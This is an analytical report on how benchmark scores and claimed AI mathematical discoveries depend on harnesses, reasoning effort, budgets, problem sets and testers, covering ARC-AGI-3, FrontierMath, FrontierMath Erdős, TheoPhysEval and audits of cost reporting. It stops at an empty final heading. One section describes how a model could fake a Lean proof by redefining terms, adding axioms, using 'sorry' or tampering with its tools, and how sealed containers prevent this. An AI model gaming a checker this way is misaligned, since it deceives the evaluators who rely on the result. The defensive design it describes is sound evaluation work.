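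The type of account and its settings would be a useful starting point for checking whether the pair's sessions were used as training data. According to Axios, OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal accounts can opt out. Records showing that OpenAI had excluded all of the pair's sessions from training would answer Buckmaster's question. If it had included some, their influence would still be uncertain, because a model learns from an enormous amount of text and nobody can easily trace one proof back to one conversation.

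For further evidence, OpenAI could give the same task to a model trained without the pair's sessions, with no access to anything published since September 7. If it found the proof, that would show the sessions weren't necessary, but the original model could still have benefited from them. If it failed, the reason could be chance or a weaker model. Checking the training records first would be much cheaper, since repeating the original search would cost millions of dollars.

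## Benchmark scores and the settings behind them

Benchmark scores are easier to check than single discoveries because the testers choose the problems in advance, know the answers and can run the test again. The same model sometimes gets a very different score when retested because the harness, budget or set of problems has changed.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether an AI can work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns no extra credit. A model that scores 99.9% has therefore matched or beaten the baseline on almost every level, which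 is harder than solving 99.9% of them. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline results for the model: 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, and 62.7% for about $26,000 with ARC Prize's Standard harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for managing long conversations, while the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize ran the model with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

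| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

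The two headline scores come from different effort settings, max in one harness and high in the other. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 points at high.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, when its older model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction, summarizing the older part of the conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%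 with a sixth as many output tokens.

Forgetting also explains why the more expensive Astra run scored lower. A model that has lost its plan has to work it out again, which adds to the cost of the run. It also makes more moves because it has learned less, and it has to reread the conversation before each one. OpenAI found that the game grids use about one token per character, so a full conversation is roughly 175,000 tokens. At Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, reading that once without a cache costs $1.75.

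Unsolved games can be the most expensive. ARC Prize planned to allow agents up to five times as many attempts as people, The Decoder reported. But failures aren't the whole explanation, because in the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs still used 49% fewer tokens. Wasted moves may also explain why max effort was the cheapest setting in the Standard harness.

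Nobody has published how much each of the two settings contributes. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may therefore matter more than retained reasoning, at least for Astra. It is also unclear why low effort scored worse than "none" in the Standard harness. ARC Prize does a single run per setting, so chance may have played a part, although 18 points is a large gap. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs went over that limit, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why in the policy.

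#### The comparison that spread

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but Sol's score came from the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The technology site TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had repeated the original comparison without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

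TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, so OpenAI's models had improved a lot even without the new harness. The two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3% on the public games. Astra's 99.9% required both the better model and the better harness.

ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who build software for a particular game. That is a good reason to exclude a harness made for one game, but a weaker reason to exclude settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The Provider Adapter score is more useful for choosing a product because it is closer to what customers get. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, though it may put models trained to keep their reasoning at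 a disadvantage. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference.

OpenAI also chose the best effort level. It states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", and TNW found that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%. That matches the score at max effort, so OpenAI probably replaced it with the slightly higher score at high effort. The six Provider Adapter runs averaged 98.3% and cost $118,000 in total. Choosing the best run added less than two points here, but it would add more on a benchmark where scores vary widely between runs.

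### o3-mini on FrontierMath

In early 2025, OpenAI announced that its small reasoning model o3-mini, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems "on the first attempt". Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, measured 11% for the same model at the same effort. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organization suggests three possible reasons for such differences:

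- *Harness*: OpenAI may have used a more powerful one.
- *Compute*: OpenAI may have let the model do more work on each problem.
- *Problem set*: OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290.

The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap between Epoch AI's 11%, or about 32 of 290 problems, and OpenAI's 32%, or about 58 of 180. This assumes that the 180 older problems all remained in the later collection, which consisted of the 290 and ten public examples. Even if the 180 included all 32 solved problems and all ten public examples, and o3-mini could solve those ten too, it would have solved 42 of the 180, or 23%, which is still nine points below OpenAI's figure.

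Access to Python can't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI's harness provided it too. The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI's run used more computation. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the reasoning records from OpenAI's high-scoring run. In a comment on the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, he said they were extremely long and that the model used the extra room to catch its own mistakes. Epoch AI's limit was much tighter. It increased the limit tenfold in November 2025, to the current million tokens per problem, which implies a limit of about 100,000 earlier that year. It is unknown how often o3-mini reached that limit.

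Glazer said Epoch AI didn't know what had produced the higher score. He listed extreme compute, tools, the harness and majority voting as possibilities. With majority voting, a system runs the model many times and submits the most common answer, so one "attempt" could contain hundreds of runs.

OpenAI's access to many of the problems could also have affected the results. Another commenter, who had written one of the problems, suspected that the company was at least indirectly optimizing its models for FrontierMath. The long records of self-correction point to computation instead, but outsiders couldn't rule out that the access had some effect.

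The 11% figure was more useful to customers, because Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance. The essay's author, a former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had tried the ordinary chat version on problems from Hungarian school competitions. It repeatedly failed a puzzle about a jumping grasshopper that five eighth- and ninth-grade pupils had solved.

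### The changing cost of o3's ARC-AGI result

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six independent answers, or samples, per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that, as she understood it, the system submitted the most common answer.

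The o3 preview had no price. ARC Prize initially put the cost of the six-sample version at about $20 per puzzle. It didn't give a cost for the other version but said it used roughly 172 times as much compute. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) estimated that version's cost at about $1.15 million by multiplying the $6,677 reported for six samples on 400 public puzzles by 172.

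ARC Prize has since changed its estimate twice. Dated notes in its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) show that it switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, in March 2025 and to the price of o3-pro in December 2025. The token counts for the 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers, are 33.5 million and 5.7 billion. Multiplying each count by each price gives the following costs.

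| Price used | Per million tokens | Six samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025, o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025, o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The $60 per million tokens comes from dividing $6,677 by the 111 million tokens used on the public puzzles. The tenfold jump in March came from a change in the stand-in for o3, not from o3 itself. OpenAI had started selling o1-pro at ten times the price of o1, as Willison noted, and ARC Prize judged o1-pro a better stand-in.

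Some of the published figures don't fit these calculations. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) gave $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. The first matches the o1-pro price, but the second is far below $34,200, and the paper doesn't explain why. ARC Prize also seems to have missed a row when it last updated its page, which still lists six samples on the public puzzles at the o1-pro price of $66,772. At the o3-pro price, they would cost about $8,900. The error makes each public puzzle appear to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although the public puzzles took fewer tokens.

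Estimates of progress also depend on which o3 price is used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, compares o3's $4,560 per puzzle with $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%, and calls this a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. The improvement would be about 2,900-fold with the March 2025 price and about 290-fold with the original price. Most of it probably came from running fewer samples in parallel rather than from better algorithms, according to the survey.

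OpenAI never sold the preview, so no later price could settle the matter. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available, and it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Two months later, OpenAI cut that model's price by 80%, to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). At that price, the six-sample run would have cost less than $3 per puzzle. The same tokens therefore cost from under $3 to $201 per puzzle, depending on the price list, and what the run cost OpenAI is still unknown.

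### Where the benchmarks stand

By September 2026, Astra was scoring close to the maximum on these benchmarks. OpenAI listed it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, in addition to the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, and Epoch AI has added unsolved problems with FrontierMath Erdős.

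A few problems can decide the ranking near the top of a scale. Nearly all the scores in OpenAI's FrontierMath comparison match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so each problem is probably worth about 2.4 points. OpenAI edited several results on its page after the launch, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. TNW reports that the FrontierMath score of a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The drop would be only four problems on a set of 41. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run.

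### What a reader needs beside a score

Six details make a score usable:

- *Model version and effort.* A preview, a released model and a later update can share a name, as the two versions of o3 did.
- *Harness.* *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which presents a system built on existing models, lists a rival at 54.0% and $30.57 per task as "Gemini 3 Pro". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* credits the same score and cost to Poetiq, a developer that submitted its own system to ARC Prize. The first label makes an assembled system look like a plain model.
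- *Attempts allowed.* This includes samples used for voting, and whether the score is the best of several runs.
- *Tokens or dollars.* Failed connections can count too. In one test of the Modality-Driven Search system, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed, and its developers blame retries for a cost of $38.99 per task in the official test, twice their own figure. They didn't measure the failure rate in the official test, though.
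- *Problem set.* The same developers compared their 76.1% on public tasks with rivals' scores on semi-private ones, a lead of 21.9 points over GPT-5.2 Pro. On the semi-private set, the lead was 18.7 points. Unfinished tasks matter as well. At high effort, the released o3 got 82% right on ARC-AGI-1, but it had answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.
- *Who ran the test.* A company knows how to get the most out of its own model and wants a high score. An independent tester can get one that is too low. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and mostly counted as wrong answers, and the model scored 2%.

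A score and its settings fit on one line. For example, GPT-6 Astra's best result is 99.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3, tested by ARC Prize at high effort with the Provider Adapter harness, in one run costing $18,817 at list prices. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported the harness, the number of samples or the cost for o3-mini's 32%.

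## Tests that fix the budget and count the failures

A benchmark with known answers can't show how often AI solves unsolved problems, and company announcements rarely report failed attempts. In 2026, researchers mostly outside the AI companies ran tests that help measure this success rate. They chose the problems first, set limits and published the failures along with the successes.

### Tao's criticism of the evidence

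The mathematician Terence Tao offers a template for claims that AI can do research in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay version of his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians: *some* AI tools will, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, be able to do *some* research-level tasks with *some* success rate. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. An announcement that AI has solved a famous problem specifies the task but often omits the expense, the supervision and the success rate, so two people who disagree about AI's abilities may be discussing different claims.

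Most of the public evidence, Tao writes, has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He lists the reasons in a single sentence, which Adamczewski and Bloom sort into four shortcomings:

- *Reporting bias*: "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody knows the success rate.
- *Costs*: companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computation used.
- *Human scaffolding*: it is unclear how much people guided the model.
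- *Contamination*: much of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data.

The two researchers add a fifth complaint, that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so a reader can't tell whether a result needed the newest model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) raises a related one, that outsiders can't replicate the companies' experiments because they know so little about how the companies ran them.

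### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid these shortcomings. Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He chose problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He also avoided pairs of problems where solving one would immediately solve the other, with one exception. That problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and Bloom made each possibility a separate conjecture.

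A model solves a conjecture by proving it or its negation in Lean. Either counts because nobody knows which of the conjectures are true. In Epoch AI's older collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a model must instead produce an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. The collection's makers estimate that no such object exists for 10–40% of the problems, which would make those problems impossible to solve.

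#### How the test prevents cheating

A model can get Lean to accept a false proof in several ways. It could redefine a word in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivial, prove a theorem that only looks similar, or add the conjecture as an axiom. It could also use Lean's "sorry" command, which makes Lean accept a step without a proof.

Epoch AI runs the model and the checker in separate software containers. The model's container is sealed and has no internet access, and only the model's Lean file leaves it. In the other container, a program called Comparator compares the submitted statement and every definition it relies on with a trusted copy. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each step. The checker never uses the model's copy of Lean, so the model gains nothing by tampering with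 that copy.

The remaining risk is mainly in the trusted statements. Fifty of them came from a public library of formalized conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI said that its staff are not Lean experts and that it was looking for more reviewers.

#### Results and cost

Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, also solved none. These scores are from the launch on September 1, and Epoch AI planned to test new models as companies released them.

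With spending capped at $300 per attempt, the 68 attempts cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 for each of the two solutions. The two successful attempts stopped early, which lowers the total only to $20,265.

Because Astra's usage was metered at Sol's lower prices, as described earlier, the actual run cost more than the intended limit. Its 65 failed attempts and the three that produced a proof, including the one that didn't count, cost about $37,000 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom put the run at roughly $20,000, which matches the intended limit but not the tokens Astra used. A solution would have cost $10,200 under the benchmark's rules, but the actual run cost about $12,400 for each of the three proofs.

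The correction for the error isn't perfect either. Astra could look up its remaining budget, but when it had spent $300, the display showed about $160. It may have worked less urgently than it would have with the correct figure.

Two successes are also too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10%. At $300 per attempt, that is between $3,000 and $80,000 per solution.

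The score of two to zero understates the evidence for a gap between Astra and the other models. Counting its later attempts, Astra solved the same two conjectures in all ten attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models each failed on both. If they had been about as good as Astra at these two conjectures, eight failures in eight attempts would be very unlikely. However, the test can't separate skill at mathematics from skill at Lean, because a model that found the right argument but couldn't formalize it would still score zero.

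Contamination is harder to rule out than cheating. No full solution was known, so no model could have memorized one, but a proof can still combine published ideas in an obvious way. According to Bloom's preliminary reading, Astra's four proofs of one conjecture used three different arguments, which would be surprising if the model were repeating a single partly memorized proof.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes an earlier database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, of which one to two percent had succeeded. Astra's 3% is slightly higher, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Bloom chose his 68 problems for their difficulty, while the database covered Erdős problems in general.

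### Alpöge's rerun of Astra's ten problems

When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, it didn't say how many of the problems an older model could have solved. Without the comparison group an experiment would normally have, readers couldn't tell whether the results came from a better model or from the decision to try these problems at all.

*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes posts by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic that supply part of the comparison. Alpöge gave the problems to Claude Fable, which was already on sale, and had solutions to five of them after 24 hours. He described the setup as "totally autonomous", with a generic prompt and no internet access.

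The five were numbers 4 to 8, which in OpenAI's list include a conjecture about quantum games and Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Ehrhart's conjecture concerns the largest convex shape whose center of mass is the only grid point inside it. If Alpöge's account is right, at least half of the ten results didn't require Astra. thezvi reports that Sol and Fable also proved the result on non-sofic groups in their chat products, but this is weaker evidence because a chat product may be able to look up a published proof.

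In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Astra might be only an incremental advance. He wondered whether OpenAI's real achievement was finding out which open problems this kind of search could solve. One informal test suggests that the models themselves have recently made some progress. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the quantum result in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version a month before the announcement, but the model didn't get very far.

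#### Why five out of ten is hard to interpret

The ten problems were all ones that Astra had solved, which biases the comparison against Fable. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems. Astra solves about ten. If Fable is then given only those ten, it solves about five, although the models are equally good. Fable would also have solved about five of the ten that Astra missed, but the comparison leaves those problems out.

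Other features of the rerun favored Fable. Unlike OpenAI, Alpöge knew in advance that an AI could solve each problem, so he could keep trying without worrying that he was wasting money. If his prompts stated the theorem to prove, they also revealed whether each conjecture was true. The posts that thezvi quotes give a time but no cost or number of attempts, so Fable might have needed far more computation than the roughly $200 worth per problem that OpenAI reported for Astra. By Tao's standards, the rerun has some of the same gaps as the announcement it tested.

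Alpöge also works for the company that makes Fable, so he had an interest in a high count. Anyone with the expertise can check the proofs he planned to post, but only people with access to his records can confirm that no information about Astra's solutions reached the model. He said Ehrhart's conjecture was the only one where both models found basically the same argument. If Fable had been copying, more of its proofs should have matched Astra's.

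thezvi argues that OpenAI should have run such a comparison itself, at least with Sol and a similar budget. The fairest version would give both models the whole list that OpenAI tried, including the problems that Astra failed to solve. FrontierMath Erdős is closer to this, since Bloom chose the list before anyone knew which model would succeed. Fable did worse there than in Alpöge's rerun, but the problems were different and it had to write its proofs in Lean.

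### Why a physics calculation costs $2 and an open problem $10,000

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Astra got 49 right for $116.28, or $2.37 per correct answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring fields much longer.

Specialists contributed the problems, often by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem, for example, was to adapt a published calculation about a five-dimensional relative of a black hole to four dimensions. An author of the original paper needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

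In TheoPhysEval, the agents could search the web and run programs but got no hints. Each had one attempt per problem, and most attempts had to finish within eight hours. The test measured cost but set no limit on spending.

| Agent's model | Correct, out of 50 | Cost of the run | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
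| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 |

The costs are at list price. For GLM, the researchers actually used a subscription that cost $180 and also covered a second run.

DeepSeek got 23 of its 50 answers wrong, though it looks like the best value in the last column. A physicist without the answer key wouldn't know which answers were wrong, and checking them all could take an expert days or weeks and cost far more than the tokens. Lean avoids this problem because its checker rejects wrong proofs at almost no cost.

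Chandra and colleagues also published separate token counts for new input, cached input and output, so outsiders can check the dollar figures. Astra used 2.93 million new input tokens, 33.55 million cached input tokens and 0.92 million output tokens. At $10 per million for new input, an assumed $1 per million for cached input and $50 per million for output, the total is $109, within about 6% of the published cost.

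The answer key needed checking too. The researchers first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. The researchers and contributors found these errors, and the experts corrected them. The only problem Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

The researchers couldn't rule out contamination here either, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 without web search, which suggests that it has memorized much of the physics literature. That is useful to a working physicist, but it means the test measures recall as well as the ability to calculate.

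#### Where the difference comes from

An open problem in FrontierMath Erdős cost about 4,300 times as much per solution as a calculation in TheoPhysEval, because each attempt cost about 129 times as much ($300 compared with $2.33) and attempts succeeded about 1/33 as often (2.9% compared with 98%).

Attempts at the calculations were cheap partly because the method already existed. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, where a known technique extends a known result. An agent that has found the right paper can follow its steps and stop when it has a number, right or wrong. In FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, an attempt ended early only if a proof was accepted.

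The success rates differ largely because of how people chose the problems. Contributors to TheoPhysEval had to know the answers to their problems, so each problem was known to be solvable. Bloom chose problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, often after decades of work.

A third test suggests that the choice of problems matters more than the subject. First Proof (2026), whose February problems OpenAI had tried, tested five AI systems in October on ten new research problems in mathematics. The people who contributed the problems already had unpublished proofs of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Astra solved seven of the ten for $36.

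| Test | Problems | Solved by Astra | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Calculations with a known answer | 49 of 50 | $2.37 |
| First Proof, October | Theorems with a short known proof | 7 of 10 | $5.14 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Conjectures that nobody had solved | 2 of 68 | $10,200 |

Proving a research theorem cost about twice as much as a physics calculation, and settling an open conjecture cost about 2,000 times as much as proving the theorem. Part of the second increase comes from having to write proofs in Lean, since First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs.

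The $2.37 therefore doesn't show that AI can do physics research for a few dollars. Calculations like these come late in a project, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something computable. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck.

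### What a fixed budget misses

A low spending limit excludes results that cost slightly more. In later attempts with larger budgets, Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known 1962 problem about networks, for $363. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as surprisingly short and elegant. Resolving another conjecture cost $617. Both attempts would have counted as failures under the benchmark's rules.

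Astra's first run had already produced one of these extra solutions by disproving a conjecture over the limit, so the later attempts added only two. Those attempts cost roughly $200,000, or about $100,000 per new solution, although some of that money went on repeating earlier successes.

Other results used far more tokens than any limit of this kind would allow. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most 6 million tokens, and OpenAI's agents wrote more than 20,000 times as many to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Even the unit distance disproof might have failed the test. The written proof was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that one Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. Assuming 12 tokens per line, writing that version out once would cost about $720. A model could therefore score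 low on FrontierMath Erdős and still be able to make famous discoveries.

Such a score can quickly become outdated. Astra had solved five conjectures in all of Epoch AI's attempts, but by October 29 Epoch AI's benchmark page listed 17 as solved. Many of these came from OpenAI's October release, in which an internal model succeeded on roughly 9% of the problems it tried. The newer model, the unknown spending per conjecture and the freedom to find a proof before formalizing it could all have helped, so the increase doesn't show what a larger budget alone would achieve.

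Whether a test limits dollars or tokens also affects its results. With $300, Sol can write up to 10 million tokens and Astra only 6 million, because Astra's tokens cost more. A test with a dollar limit therefore measures value for money, and a price cut can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of a million output tokens per run, with four runs per problem, for the older collection of open problems. A token limit removes the effect of prices but favors large models, which use more computation for each token.

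#### Problems picked by an expert

Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. He thinks one new insight could possibly settle all seven, though this would be surprising. That would add ten percentage points to a model's score for one discovery.

The choice also works against AI because Bloom could include only problems that were still open in August, which ruled out those AI had already solved, such as the unit distance problem. He estimated that there were three to five of similar caliber. If he had drawn up the list a year earlier and included four of them, AI systems together would have solved six of 72 by September, or 8%. Any benchmark of open problems starts with this bias because it leaves out earlier successes.

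Picking problems without an expert also has drawbacks. The 353 statements that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tried were those that volunteers had already formalized, including variants and parts of the same problem. A success rate on such a list depends less on one person's taste, but it is weak evidence of whether the solved problems were important.

A fixed list also can't reward useful work that falls short of a solution. If a model showed that a conjecture on the list implies a famous unsolved one, such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians might consider the question settled for practical purposes, but the model would score zero.

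#### Several budgets instead of one

Running the same list at several budgets would answer some of these objections, and Adamczewski and Bloom hope that someone will do it. In a small example, First Proof tested both Astra alone and ProofCouncil, an academic harness built around the same model. Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. The average cost per solved problem rose from about $5 to $210, but the two additional solutions cost $926 each.

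Spending alone doesn't guarantee success. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run on the same ten problems, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

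## Audits of how research papers report cost

Research papers document costs better than company announcements do in one respect, since more papers now name the hardware behind their experiments. But the audits so far suggest that papers rarely report what it cost to run an AI system, and that they often leave out failed or preliminary runs.

### Twelve benchmark papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two scores that differed by about ten points, though both were for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which one to cite.

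They then examined 12 well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld, GAIA, AgentBench, VisualWebArena, Mind2Web and MLE-bench. The other four, HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP, are older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. One auditor scored each paper on five items, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

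| Item | What a paper should state | Average, agent benchmarks | Average, older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks and grading program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software, tools, stopping rule and exact test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method and passes per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
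| Failures | Counts of each kind of failure, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All items | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Cost reporting scored lowest in the audit of the eight agent benchmark papers. Any one of a token count, a dollar figure or a running time would have earned full credit, but the auditor found none of these in any of the papers.

That average of zero may be slightly too low. The AgentBench paper gave a rough number of model calls, and the auditor considered giving it half credit, which would have raised the average to 0.06. The full texts of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load, so the auditor read only their abstracts and the instructions in their code repositories, and may have missed a cost figure in either paper.

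The older benchmarks' average cost score of 0.50 looks too high. The MBPP paper received full credit for reporting the computation used in training, while SWE-bench received none for the same kind of information. If MBPP were also scored zero, the older benchmarks would average 0.25.

An audit of 12 papers can show that an omission is common among them, but not how common it is in the literature. If a fifth of all agent-benchmark papers reported costs, a random sample of eight would still include none that did about one time in six. The eight in the audit weren't chosen at random, and later papers that report scores on the same benchmarks may disclose more. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their work a pilot and recommend an audit of 50 to 100 papers with a second auditor. They found omissions in the 12 papers but no false statements.

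### Why a missing cost matters

Two years earlier, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) had shown in *AI Agents That Matter* that leaving out costs can mislead researchers about which ideas work. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, they reran three elaborate coding agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which debug their code, explore alternatives or reflect on their mistakes. For comparison, they ran a plain model up to five times per problem, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests.

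The plain model was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion. LDB and Reflexion cost over 50% more than the plain model, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Many researchers had credited debugging and reflection for the agents' high scores, but simple retrying could explain those scores. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that researchers can't identify progress from accuracy alone, because anyone can raise it by paying for more attempts. They left open whether the elaborate methods help on harder problems.

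### How costs escape the record

In their survey of autonomous research agents, Ding and colleagues describe several ways a paper can leave out much of a system's cost without stating anything false.

Some papers compare systems that had unequal budgets. A new agent may sample a hundred answers where an older one sampled only one, and papers rarely report whether the two had the same budget.

A cost report can also leave out *hidden calls inside the harness*, which may call a model to check answers, summarize or retry, as well as to run the agent. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of calls for agents that use websites in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* One system, ReasoningBank, has a model write down lessons from earlier tasks. On a discussion site modeled on Reddit, its agent used 54,300 tokens per task, and the calls that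 maintained its memory used another 22,500. An agent without a memory used 75,200. Counting only the agent's own calls would suggest that ReasoningBank used 28% fewer tokens, when it used 2% more.

The last is *work done in advance*. A system can prepare notes, tools or partial results before the test begins, which makes each task appear to need little computation. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) is unusual in counting this work. It reports 4.9 million tokens for building a collection of skills for a catapult task. Spread over the 50 test episodes, that adds 98,000 tokens to each. Over 5,000 episodes it would add only 980, so preparation can be worthwhile for a system that people use often. A paper needs to state both the resources used for preparation and the number of uses.

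### A gain that disappears at equal budgets

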